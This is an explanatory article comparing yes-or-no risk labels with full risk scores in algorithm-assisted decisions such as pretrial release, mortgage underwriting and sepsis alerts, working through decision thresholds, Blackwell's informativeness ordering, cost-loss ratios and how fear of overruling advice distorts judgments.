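# Yes-or-no labels versus risk scores in decisions made with algorithmic advice

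## How a risk score becomes a yes-or-no label

Risk assessment algorithms use records of past cases to estimate how likely a new case is to end badly, such as a defendant missing a court date, a borrower defaulting on a loan or a hospital patient developing sepsis. A judge, loan officer or doctor then makes the decision, using the algorithm's output as one input. According to *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), a person usually makes the final decision because someone has to carry the legal liability and because the person may have information that the algorithm lacks.

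Many systems calculate a probability but show the decision-maker only a label ("low risk" or "high risk") or a recommended action. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this coarsening, which means replacing a fine score with fewer categories. The alternative is full disclosure, which means showing the score itself.

Suppose an algorithm estimates a 35% chance that a newly arrested man will miss his court date if the judge releases him. The number is realistic. *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court and Probation Department of Calaveras County, California, lists people with the worst failure-to-appear score as 65% likely to appear. The PSA is a scoring tool that many US courts use before trial. Suppose also that the system's designers set the cutoff, the score at which the label changes, at 30%. The judge's screen then shows "high risk", as it would for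 a man at 90%, while a man at 29% would be labeled "low risk". The judge has to choose between the cautious action (detain) and the permissive action (release) without seeing that about two in three people with this score come back to court.

The two-in-three figure holds only if the score is calibrated, meaning that predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give the example of 100 women with a predicted cancer risk of 30%, among whom doctors should expect to find 30 malignancies. Calibration can fail when a tool is used in a new place. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps courts adopt the Public Safety Assessment, warns in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* that a court new to the tool does not know the local success rate for each score. The lowest score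 corresponded to a success rate of about 90% where researchers developed and tested the tool, but the rate may differ in another county.

The judge also has private information, meaning knowledge about the case that the algorithm's score does not reflect. In the talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) mention the police officer's affidavit about the arrest and what a defence attorney can report about the defendant's family and job. A person with no criminal history who is charged with a first-degree violent offence will score very low on the Public Safety Assessment, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. A judge who has read the charge therefore knows something important that the scores barely reflect.

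### Where the decision threshold comes from

Either action can turn out to be a mistake. Detaining a man who would have come back is needless caution, and releasing one who then disappears is a missed bad outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, write c_I for the cost of needless caution and c_II for the cost of a missed bad outcome, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of the bad outcome is p, the permissive action has an expected loss (an average cost of errors) of p × c_II. The cautious action has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c_I. The two are equal when

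p × c_II = (1 − p) × c_I

and solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

The cautious action has the lower expected loss when p is above p*, and the permissive action does when p is below it. Here p is the probability the decision-maker reaches after combining the algorithm's output with any private information.

A judge who considers a missed court date four times as bad as a needless detention has a threshold of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. For the man at 35%, release has an expected loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 and detention one of 0.65 × 1 = 0.65, so without other information this judge should detain him. A colleague who weighs the two errors equally has a threshold of 50% and should release him, because the expected loss is 0.35 from release and 0.65 from detention. The "high risk" label is less useful to the colleague because it covers both 35% and 80%. The first judge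 should detain at either risk, but the colleague should detain only at 80% and so needs to know which it is.

Harms in medicine are easier to quantify, and Wynants and colleagues do so for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the share of patients who die or suffer severe harm at 95% when a cancer is missed, 15% when it is found and treated, and 5% when a benign tumour is needlessly operated on. Missing a cancer therefore raises the risk by 80 percentage points and needless surgery raises it by 5, so the threshold for operating is 5 / (5 + 80), about 6%. By this threshold, a woman at 7% should have the operation even though her tumour is very probably benign. A 6% threshold means accepting 16 needless operations to detect one cancer. Someone more averse to risk might accept more needless operations and set the threshold as low as 1%.

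An algorithm's training data doesn't determine how serious each kind of error is. Designers who choose the cutoff that classifies the most cases correctly in effect treat both kinds of error as equally serious, which Wynants and colleagues call rarely appropriate. On the ADNEX data, that method gives a cutoff of 31%, which catches 88% of the cancers and correctly clears 85% of the benign tumours. A cutoff of 6% catches 98% of the cancers but correctly clears only 61% of the benign tumours. The 31% cutoff also shows a calibration problem, because a calibrated score should produce the fewest errors at a cutoff of 50%. Tumours that the model placed between 31% and 50% must therefore have been malignant more often than not.

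The cutoff and the decision threshold are easy to confuse because both are points on the same scale. The designer sets the cutoff once for everybody, whereas the decision threshold depends on the consequences a particular decision-maker faces, and it can change. Wynants and colleagues note that American heart associations lowered the accepted risk threshold for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013 and that a later US guideline raised it. A doctor who sees the score can apply a new threshold the same day, while one who sees only the label has to wait for someone to change the cutoff. Convenience also influences where cutoffs are set. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes how guidelines favour memorable round numbers, which puts patients between the round number and the better threshold at extra risk.

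### Three outputs in use

The Public Safety Assessment's outputs include two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors the assessment uses, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear. Software converts the factors into points and the points into scores. In the points table reproduced by Imai and colleagues, a failure-to-appear score of 6 requires all seven available points, so the person must have a pending charge, a prior conviction, at least two missed court dates in the past two years and another from before that. The Calaveras sheet lists a 65% likelihood of appearing for this group.

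For new violent arrest, the judge sees only whether a flag is present. The flag is based on another six-point scale, on which 1 to 3 means no flag and 4 to 6 means a flag, according to a scoring sheet from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2020). The tool therefore loses detail about violence risk twice, first when it converts points to six levels and again when it reduces those levels to two. Under the organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must report the three results separately and may not merge them into one score.

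A separate, locally written rule produces the overall recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula combines the three results with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). Calaveras County maps the two six-point scores to three release levels, the highest of which adds a monthly office visit. New Orleans used five risk levels, moved defendants with a violence flag up one level, and attached a detention hearing to the top level.

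That last step conflicts with the organisation's later guidance. Its guide to *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* says that the local rule is for choosing release conditions and should not include detention. The guide also advises against colouring cells red because, it says, even the highest scorers are more likely to succeed than to fail. The Calaveras figures support this for court appearance but not for new arrests, where the sheet lists people with the top score as 47% likely to stay arrest-free.

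Mortgage underwriting software can combine credit risk and loan eligibility in one label. Fannie Mae, the US company that buys home loans from lenders, has a system called Desktop Underwriter that labels loans Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution or Out of Scope. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023), an Approve/Ineligible loan meets the company's credit risk standards but breaks a product rule or falls outside what the company currently wants to buy. "Ineligible" is therefore not a judgment about whether the borrower will repay. "Refer with Caution" is not a denial either, since Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lets lenders consider underwriting the loan by hand if serious errors in the credit report led to that result and the loan type allows it.

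Hospital alerts are the starkest case, because patients on one side of the cutoff trigger no alert at all. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and that 731 US hospitals were using it in August 2025. An alert appears when the score passes a cutoff that each health system chooses. The score is not an absolute probability, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At a cutoff of 25, they counted about six false alerts for every true one when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. By the threshold formula, that ratio would be acceptable if missing a case of sepsis were more than six times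 as harmful as a needless response. Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so copying another hospital's cutoff is risky.

### Categories, recommendations and automation

Coarsening a score, recommending an action and automating the decision are separate design choices, though people often treat them as one. Coarsening reduces the number of values a score can take. The Public Safety Assessment does this mildly in its six-point scales and severely in its violence flag, but neither includes a recommendation to the judge. A recommendation replaces a description of the case with an action. To choose that action, designers must judge how bad each of the two possible errors would be, and no risk score contains that judgment. Designers can add a recommendation without hiding the numbers. The Calaveras sheet,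 for example, prints a success rate beside every score and a release level in the cells of its grid.

In practice, the distinction between describing a risk and recommending an action is often unclear. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to test. Regulators have struggled with the same distinction. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration stated that software that gives a risk score for a specific disease provides a specific diagnostic output, which counted against exempting it from regulation as a medical device. The agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) guidance drops that statement, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* noted.

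Automation goes further than a yes-or-no label because it takes the decision away from the person. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat it separately, comparing a judge alone, a judge with the algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone. Dane County used only the first two. Judges there who received a yes-or-no recommendation still went against it in about a quarter of cases, so even this simple output left the decision to them. Having the recommendation did not make them significantly more accurate.

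Studies use risk terms differently. McLaughlin and Spiess apply "safe" and "risky" to actions. Jailing a defendant is the safe action in their model, so the "safe" recommendation goes to the defendants most likely to offend or disappear, whom most readers would call high-risk. In what follows, a label such as "high risk" always describes the case, and "cautious" and "permissive" describe the action. In lending studies, a higher score can also mean lower risk, as in Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan decisions, where it means repayment is more likely. Risk here always means the chance of the bad outcome.

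Researchers disagree about whether the person making the decision should see a score or a label. Wynants and colleagues favour the continuous score for most clinical decisions but make an exception for emergencies, where there is little time to deliberate. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that well-placed categories can work better than the full score when people misjudge how much weight to give it, and McLaughlin and Spiess worry about people who are afraid to overrule a recommendation. The algorithm's accuracy cannot settle the disagreement, because the same estimate can be shown as "35%", "high risk" or "detain". The relevant comparison is which output, with the same algorithm and the same person, leads to final decisions with the lowest expected loss over many cases.

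## What a label discards when the user reasons well

Scores and labels are easiest to compare when the decision-maker reads the output correctly and then takes the action with the lower expected loss. Such a person does at least as well, on average, with a score as with a label made from it. A judge who sees a score of 35% and knows that the cutoff is 30% can work out that the label would have been "high risk" and do what the label would have prompted. Sometimes the exact number will justify a different and better decision.

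The statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, gave this idea a general form. He called source A more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, a person with A can achieve any expected losses that a person with B can. He proved that A is more informative whenever merging or randomly scrambling A's values can produce B's output. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, call this process garbling. Turning a score into a label is a simple case of it.

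It is harder to prove the reverse claim, that if A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem, then B must be a garbled version of A. Blackwell's 1951 proof covered only problems with two possible states of the world, such as a defendant who will or will not return to court. Others extended it to experiments with finitely many possible results, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

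The result still holds when the judge has private information. Blackwell showed that if signal A is more informative than signal B, it remains so when a person combines each of them with the same independent evidence. When the label is computed from the score, the other evidence doesn't need to be independent, because a judge who has the score can recompute the label whatever else is in the file.

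The theorem assumes a user who reasons well, so it doesn't cover people who misread a score or follow advice too closely. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use displays of data, distinguishes four ways a person can fall short of this ideal: starting from the wrong prior beliefs, misreading the display, failing to update correctly on what it shows, or choosing the wrong action given the resulting belief. With Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, she looked at 35 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour in decisions made with AI. Only six gave participants enough information to work out the best decision.

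Labels are harder to use than scores in one respect. A calibrated score of 35% is already a probability, but a user can convert "high risk" into a probability only by knowing the cutoff and how scores are distributed above it.

### When the label loses nothing

A label is as good as the score for a judge who has no private information and whose decision threshold equals the cutoff. Suppose that scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that the cutoff is 50%, and that the judge considers a mistaken release as bad as a mistaken detention. The judge will release everyone below 50% and detain everyone above it, whether given the score or the label. The average risk is 25% in the "low risk" group and 75% in the "high risk" group, so the judge is wrong in a quarter of cases.

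More categories would not necessarily help this judge. If the system divided the scale into three equal parts, the judge would be wrong in one-sixth of the cases in the bottom and top thirds. In the middle third, where the average risk is 50%, the judge would be wrong half the time. The overall error rate would rise from 25% to about 28%. This doesn't contradict Blackwell, because nobody can tell from "middle third" which side of 50% a defendant is on. His ordering is partial, and it ranks the full score above both the yes-or-no label and the three-part one, but neither label above the other.

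A label is harmless when the same action is best for every score it covers. A surgeon who accepts the 6% threshold for ovarian tumours and has no information beyond the model's inputs loses nothing by seeing a label cut at 6% instead of the score. If the surgeon also has a reassuring finding from a physical examination, that finding might justify waiting at 7% but not at 70%, and both scores get the same label.

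### What private information does to the loss

McLaughlin and Spiess use two small examples that show how much the discarded information can matter. They give the set-ups, and the losses follow by direct calculation. In both, the person observes a number H and the algorithm receives a number M. The numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each kind of error counts as a loss of 1, so the expected loss is the share of decisions that are wrong.

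In the first example, called the sharp one, the outcome is bad whenever H + M is at least 1. Neither the user's information nor the algorithm's is enough to determine the outcome, but the two together are. The algorithm's score is M, because that is the chance that H is large enough to bring the total to at least 1.

Without advice, the person sees only H, and the probability of a bad outcome is H. The best rule is to take the cautious action when H is above 1/2. The chance of error is then the smaller of H and 1 − H, which averages 1/4.

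With a label whose cutoff is 1/2, "low risk" means that M is below 1/2. If H is also below 1/2, the total can't reach 1 and the person can safely take the permissive action. If H is above 1/2, the probability of a bad outcome is 2H − 1, which climbs from 0 to 1 as H goes from 1/2 to 1. The person therefore faces the same problem as without the label, but only in half of the range of H. The error rate is 1/4 in that half and zero in the other, or 1/8 overall. The "high risk" case is symmetric.

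The same reasoning applies to K equal categories. Each category leaves the person in doubt over a range of H that is 1/K wide, so the expected loss is 1/(4K), or 1/12 for three categories. With the full score, the person knows both numbers and makes no errors. The full score therefore reduces the expected loss by 1/4, twice the reduction of 1/8 from the yes-or-no label.

In the noisy example, H and M only shift the odds:

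P(bad) = (M + H) / 2

Someone who knew both numbers would still often be wrong. The algorithm's score is (1 + 2M)/4, so it stays between 25% and 75%.

If the probability of a bad outcome is p, the best action has an expected loss equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p, or 1/2 − |p − 1/2|. Without advice, p is 1/4 + H/2, which is spread evenly between 25% and 75%, so the expected loss averages 3/8, or 0.375. With the score, the expected loss is 1/2 − |M + H − 1|/2. The average distance between M + H and 1 is 1/3, so the loss averages 1/3, or 0.333. With the label "low risk", M averages 1/4 and the expected loss is 1/2 − |H − 3/4|/2. The average distance between H and 3/4 is 5/16, so the loss averages 11/32, or 0.344. The label "high risk" gives the same average loss.

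The label now keeps 75% of the score's value: it removes 1/32 of loss where the score removes 1/24.

| Output | Loss, sharp example | Share of score's value kept | Loss, noisy example | Share of score's value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.250 | 0% | 0.375 | 0% |
| Label cut in the middle | 0.125 | 50% | 0.344 | 75% |
| Three equal categories | 0.083 | 67% | 0.338 | 89% |
| Six equal categories | 0.042 | 83% | 0.334 | 97% |
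| Full score | 0 | 100% | 0.333 | 100% |

The person follows the same rules in both examples, but the loss from each changed decision differs. With the score, the cautious action is right when H is above 1 − M. With the label "low risk", the person can only use the average M and so takes the cautious action when H is above 3/4. These rules lead to different actions in one case in eight. In the sharp example, each of those cases is a definite error with a loss of 1. In the noisy example, the worse action is only slightly more likely to turn out wrong in those cases, and the extra loss averages 1/12. The gap between the label and the score in the noisy example is therefore 1/8 × 1/12 = 1/96.

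Doubling the number of categories halves the number of changed decisions in both examples. In the noisy example, it also halves the average loss per changed decision, because the options are closer in value in the decisions that still change. K categories therefore keep 1 − 1/K of the score's value in the sharp example and 1 − 1/K² in the noisy one.

Court appearances and loan repayments are probably more like the noisy example, since even a complete file rarely shows for certain what someone will do. If so, a six-level scale like those in the Public Safety Assessment could lose very little. In the noisy example, though, even the score doesn't help much. Per 1,000 decisions, the person makes 375 errors alone, 344 with the label and 333 with the score. The example also favours the label by assuming that the two errors are equally serious and that the cutoff is in the middle of the scale.

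### When the user's costs do not match the cutoff

Suppose again that the judge has no private information and that the scores are calibrated and evenly spread, with a cutoff of 50%. This time a missed bad outcome is nine times as bad as needless caution, so the decision threshold is 10%. The average risk is 25% among defendants labeled "low risk" and 75% among those labeled "high risk". Both are above 10%, so the judge should take the cautious action whatever the label is. Half of the defendants would have caused no trouble, so the expected loss is 0.50, the same as with no algorithm.

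With the score, the judge can release the tenth of defendants whose risk is below 10%. Their average risk is 5%, so they contribute a loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 9 = 0.045. The rest have an average risk of 55%, and detaining them contributes 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The total loss is 0.45. A label alone would give the same loss if its cutoff were moved to 10%.

The label becomes worthless well before the costs are as lopsided as nine to one:

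| Cost of a missed bad outcome (needless caution = 1) | Decision threshold | Loss with no advice | Loss with label cut at 50% | Loss with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

At three to one, the threshold has dropped to the average risk of the "low risk" group, and the label can no longer change what a careful judge does. At nine to one, a judge who obeyed the label and released everyone marked "low risk" would have an expected loss of 1.25, much worse than that of a judge who ignored it.

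Weather forecasters have studied this problem for decades. In the standard version, a person can pay a cost C for protection or risk a larger loss L if bad weather comes. Protection is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather is above C/L, the cost-loss ratio. This ratio is the decision threshold in different notation. Needless protection wastes C, while failing to protect when bad weather comes loses an extra L − C, because avoiding the damage would have cost C. The threshold formula then gives C/(C + L − C), which is C/L. A fruit grower who can spend $1,000 to save a $10,000 crop from frost has a ratio of 10% and faces the same nine-to-one problem as the judge.

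In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy used this model to compare yes-or-no forecasts, probability forecasts, perfect forecasts and "climatological" forecasts, which give only the long-run frequency of the weather in question. He found that when the probabilities are calibrated, they are worth more than yes-or-no or climatological forecasts at every cost-loss ratio. A forecaster who issues a yes-or-no forecast to the public has to assume a typical ratio, and the forecast serves people badly if their own ratio is far from it.

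Murphy's result depends on calibration. He found that when probabilities are unreliable, a yes-or-no forecast can be worth more to users with certain cost-loss ratios. The miscalibrated ovarian tumour scores suggest how this can happen. A doctor who weighed both errors equally and took the scores at face value would operate when the score was above 50%, and would make more mistakes than one who followed a label with a 31% cutoff, the most accurate one. Blackwell's theorem still holds, because a doctor who knew about the miscalibration could correct for it. In the real and hypothetical sets of forecasts Murphy examined, moderately unreliable probabilities were still worth more than yes-or-no forecasts at most, if not all, cost-loss ratios.

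Current forecasts fit this pattern. *Decisions decisions*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, measures a forecast's value as the share of a perfect forecast's benefit that it delivers. The centre's ensemble, which derives probabilities from many model runs, has a higher value than its single high-resolution forecast at all cost-loss ratios. This comparison is not a clean test of format, because the two forecasts also differ in the information behind them.

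The same scale applies to the judge's label. The formula in *Predictability and economic value* combines the share of bad outcomes that a warning catches, the share of good outcomes that it wrongly flags, how common bad outcomes are, and the user's cost-loss ratio. The label cut at 50% catches 75% of bad outcomes and wrongly flags 25% of good ones. For an obedient user with a ratio of 50%, the label gives half the benefit of a perfect forecast. At a ratio of 10%, its value is −1.5, so obeying it adds 1.5 times as much loss as a perfect forecast would remove.

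### Why advice needs a different cutoff from automation

If an algorithm makes the decision itself, its cutoff should equal the decision threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if it only advises a person who has private information, its cutoff should generally be different.

Their sharp example makes the point without difficult mathematics. Let the cutoff be m, so that "low risk" means M is at most m. That label appears in a share m of cases and leaves the person in doubt over a range of H that is m wide. The label "high risk" appears in a share 1 − m of cases and leaves a doubtful range of width 1 − m. The expected loss is therefore

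A × (m² + (1 − m)²), where A = c_I × c_II / (2 × (c_I + c_II))

A is the average loss within a doubtful range, and it is the only term that depends on the costs of the two errors. The part in brackets is smallest at m = 1/2 whatever those costs are.

With costs of nine to one, the person alone and the algorithm alone, at its best cutoff of 10%, each have an expected loss of A = 0.45. When the algorithm advises the person, the loss is 0.369 with a 10% cutoff and 0.225 with a 50% cutoff. If the decision is automatic, the cutoff has to reflect the costs because nobody weighs them afterwards. A person who receives advice does weigh them, so the cutoff should be chosen to reduce that person's uncertainty. A 10% cutoff does this poorly because it puts nine out of ten cases in the same group.

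The best cutoff is one-half only in this example. Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023), in *Coarse Information Design*, study where to put the cutoffs in general when the number of categories is fixed. They find that categories should be narrower where cases are common and where extra information is worth more. They measure this worth at each point by the curvature of the value function, which is how sharply the best achievable payoff bends as the estimate changes. Each optimal cutoff is an average of the points between the means of the two neighbouring categories, weighted by this curvature.

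When the user has no private information, the slope of their expected payoff as a function of the risk score changes only at the decision threshold, so the label's cutoff belongs there. Private information makes the slope change over a range of scores, because the score at which the decision changes depends on what else the user knows.

The two cutoffs are far apart in the noisy example with nine-to-one costs. The permissive action is right only when (M + H)/2 is below 10%, so M matters only when it is below 0.2. The curvature is constant in that range, so the rule puts the label's cutoff halfway between 0.2 and the average M in the low group. This gives M = 0.133, or a score of about 32%. An automatic system should use a cutoff of 10%. Because the score never falls below 25% in this example, that system would always take the cautious action, and a label with the same cutoff would mark everyone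 "high risk". The choice of cutoff has little effect on the expected loss here, since even the full score lowers it only from 0.500 to 0.493.

The designer therefore needs to know about the user as well as the outcome. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) describe users by what they would do without a recommendation and whether they would comply with one. They then choose recommendations for their effect on the final decision.

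### Information lost is not decision value lost

Information theory offers another way to measure what a label discards, usually in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. These measures are convenient because people can use them without judging how harmful different errors are, but for the same reason they can be badly misleading about decisions.

Suppose the nine-to-one judge sees cases with evenly spread scores. The full score carries about 0.28 bits of information about the outcome. A label cut at 50% keeps 0.19 bits (68%) but doesn't help the judge at all, while a label cut at 10% keeps only 0.08 bits (28%) and helps as much as the full score. A designer who tried to preserve as many bits as possible would therefore choose the 50% cut.

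Rauh and colleagues give an example in which the signal with more bits leads to worse decisions. The world has three states, and in one of them no action earns anything. One signal is good at detecting that irrelevant state. The other carries fewer bits but is better at separating the two states in which the choice matters. The best expected payoff is 3/8 with the first signal and 1/2 with the second. Rauh and colleagues also report that coarse-graining can improve a signal. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because they coarsen the state of the world before the signal is generated, whereas a label coarsens the output afterwards.

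Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, has a similar limitation. *Quantifying Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions* (Izumo, 2025) uses it to measure the information lost when scores are grouped into categories. The method spreads the cases in each category evenly over the scores that category covers, then calculates how far this reconstruction is from the original distribution. In the paper's example, a teacher chooses a pass mark for ten pupils who take a test marked from 0 to 10. A pass mark of 7, which only the pupil with 10 reaches, gives the smallest divergence, 0.381. But if a score of 6 is enough to follow the next course, the pass mark should be 6, even though the divergence rises to 0.421. Izumo concludes that minimising divergence is the wrong aim when the purpose is to reduce the harm from errors.

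His measure is zero whenever the original scores are spread evenly within each category. By this measure, the label cut at 50% loses nothing in the evenly spread examples above, because anyone can reconstruct the overall distribution of scores from it. But the judge needs the particular defendant's score, which the reconstruction doesn't provide.

Each of these measures still suits particular purposes. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed his version for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, show that a score measured in bits matches the expected returns of a gambler who bets in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Bits therefore measure decision value for one unusual kind of decision. Lyu and colleagues show that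 squared error is the right criterion when the value function has the same curvature everywhere. It does in the noisy example with equal costs, where the extra loss from coarsening is exactly half the average squared distance between M and the mean of its category.

### Measuring what one party adds to the other

The calculations so far assume that the analyst knows how the person's and the algorithm's information relate to the outcome. In practice, the analyst has only records of cases. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate from such records how much one party's information could improve the other's decisions.

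They start from an ideal decision-maker who knows the statistical relationship between the available information and the outcome. Let R(V) be the average payoff this decision-maker can get using information V, and let D be the decisions that an agent, such as a doctor, has already made. The agent-complementary information value of V is

ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V together) − R(D)

Any information the doctor used should show up in the doctor's decisions. If V is the algorithm's score, a large value of the measure means the score contains useful information that those decisions don't reflect. An analyst can also swap the roles and ask what the doctor's decisions add to the score.

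To estimate the value the score adds to the doctor's decisions, the analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the score. The analyst then picks the best action in each case under each model's prediction and averages the difference in payoff. The models need to be calibrated and tested on cases they weren't trained on. Otherwise the estimate will overstate the score's value.

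Guo and colleagues applied this to chest X-rays, using blood test results as the outcome. Each of the five AI models they tried added information to the radiologists' written reports, and vice versa. In deepfake detection, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the task, while people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their final decisions contained only about 30%, so they left much of the useful information unused.

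A high complementary value therefore shows what people could achieve with a model's advice, and they may achieve much less. In an experiment with 421 participants who estimated house prices, Guo and colleagues compared two AI models of almost equal accuracy. Only one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. Measured by squared error, that model had nearly twice the complementary value of the other, yet it reduced participants' average percentage error by 6.2 points, compared with 6.0 for the other. When the display also highlighted where each model could add information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

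The paper also analyses earlier data on four tasks and reports that complementary value predicts how much people improve with AI. The relationship is loose, since people improved more on the city-guessing task than on the census task, even though city guessing had the lowest complementary value of the four.

The method also works without a fixed payoff. Guo and colleagues calculate the value of two signals at every possible decision threshold. If one signal is at least as valuable as the other at every threshold, it is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Murphy made the same kind of comparison across cost-loss ratios. This approach is useful when doctors or judges disagree about how bad each error is.

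Coarse records of people's judgments can distort the estimate, however. In the sharp example, suppose the analyst knows only whether the person, deciding alone, chose the cautious action, and therefore only whether H is above 1/2. The analyst would then estimate the value of the algorithm's score as 1/8, although its true value to the person is 1/4. For a label cut at 1/2, the estimate would be zero. When the person's decision and the label agree, the label changes nothing, and when they disagree, the outcome is a coin toss as far as the analyst can tell. But the person knows H exactly, and with that label would make half as many errors. To estimate what a label is worth, an analyst needs to record people's own judgments as probabilities, because yes-or-no decisions leave out much of what they know.

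## Why telling people less can improve decisions

The case for showing the score depends on users reading it correctly and wanting only the best outcome. But decision-makers may be afraid to overrule advice, give a score the wrong weight, or stop checking cases once the score looks decisive. They may also have different goals from the people who built the algorithm. Economists and computer scientists have developed theories about each of these problems. The theories lead to different kinds of coarsening of the score, so the right kind for a given courtroom or bank depends on which theory describes it.

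### Fear of overruling advice

McLaughlin and Spiess assume a judge who understands the advice perfectly but suffers personally for certain mistakes. Releasing a man who then disappears is bad for everyone, but it is worse for the judge if the algorithm recommended detention, because critics can point to the ignored advice. McLaughlin and Spiess call this recommendation-dependent preferences, meaning that the advice changes what the judge wants as well as what the judge believes.

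They add a penalty Δ_II to the judge's loss when the judge takes the permissive action against advice and the outcome is bad. A second penalty, Δ_I, applies when the judge takes the cautious action against advice and the outcome would have been good. The decision threshold then depends on the recommendation:

after a cautious recommendation: c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

after a permissive recommendation: (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

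A judge who assigns a loss of 1 to each type of error normally has a detention threshold of 50%. If the personal penalty Δ_II is 2, a "detain" recommendation lowers that threshold to 25%. The judge will then detain a man whose risk is 35%, even though releasing him has the lower expected loss when the personal penalty is excluded.

The penalty could come from institutions. A doctor who harms a patient may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and an algorithm's recommendation can come to count as accepted practice. The two penalties are probably unequal, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. The penalty could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the judge compares each result with what would have happened had they followed the advice, and weighs losses λ times as much as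 gains, the same thresholds follow with Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II.

Advice can then lead to worse decisions than no advice. Suppose a judge's own information puts half of all defendants at a risk of 20% and the other half at 80%. A judge who decides alone and considers both kinds of error equally bad releases the first group, detains the second and is wrong in 20% of cases. Suppose an algorithm then gives slightly informative advice, recommending detention for half of each group. In the first group, the risk is 25% for those it recommends detaining and 15% for the rest. In the second group, the figures are 85% and 75%. A judge who didn't fear going against the advice would decide as before, because it moves no defendant's risk across 50%. But if Δ_II is 3, the threshold after a "detain" recommendation falls to 20%, and the judge also detains the defendants at 25%. They make up a quarter of all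 cases, and the error rate among them rises from 25% to 75%, which raises the overall error rate from 20% to 32.5%.

The designer could avoid the damage here by recommending release for everyone, because ignoring that recommendation carries no penalty. If ignoring either recommendation carries a penalty, the damage may be unavoidable. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every rule for issuing yes-or-no recommendations does worse than giving no recommendation.

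A milder remedy is to issue the over-followed recommendation less often. In the sharp example, where the outcome is bad whenever H + M is at least 1, the best label has an expected loss of 0.125 when both kinds of error count equally. A penalty of 2 for wrongly ignoring "detain" raises the loss to 0.141. The best cutoff then moves from M = 1/2 to 5/9, so the algorithm recommends detention in 44% of cases instead of 50%, but this lowers the loss only to 0.139. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the cutoff should move in this direction beyond this example, but only for small penalties and under regularity conditions.

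A neutral message helps much more in this example. Suppose the algorithm can also recommend neither action, and the judge fears no penalty when it does. The best cutoffs are then M = 0.36 and M = 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.089. Most of the improvement comes from having a third category, which would lower the loss by 0.042 even for a judge who never feared a penalty. The reduction is larger for the fearful judge, at 0.050, because the neutral message also means that fear distorts fewer decisions.

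There is also always a way to use the neutral message that does at least as well as both the judge alone and the algorithm alone. Always sending the neutral message gives the same result as the judge deciding unaided. If the algorithm instead always gives a recommendation, the result is at least as good as the algorithm's own, because the judge can follow the recommendation without penalty and will deviate only when doing so lowers the expected loss, including the penalty. The designer can choose the better of these two policies or mix them.

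### Withholding the middling scores

Replacing the recommendation with a score doesn't necessarily remove the fear, because a judge may read any score above 50% as a recommendation to detain. In the noisy example, where the chance of a bad outcome is (M + H)/2, a fearless judge who sees the score and weighs both kinds of error equally makes 333 errors per 1,000 decisions. If Δ_II is 2 and applies whenever the score is above 50%, the judge detains everyone with such a score, regardless of the private information, and errors rise to 354 per 1,000.

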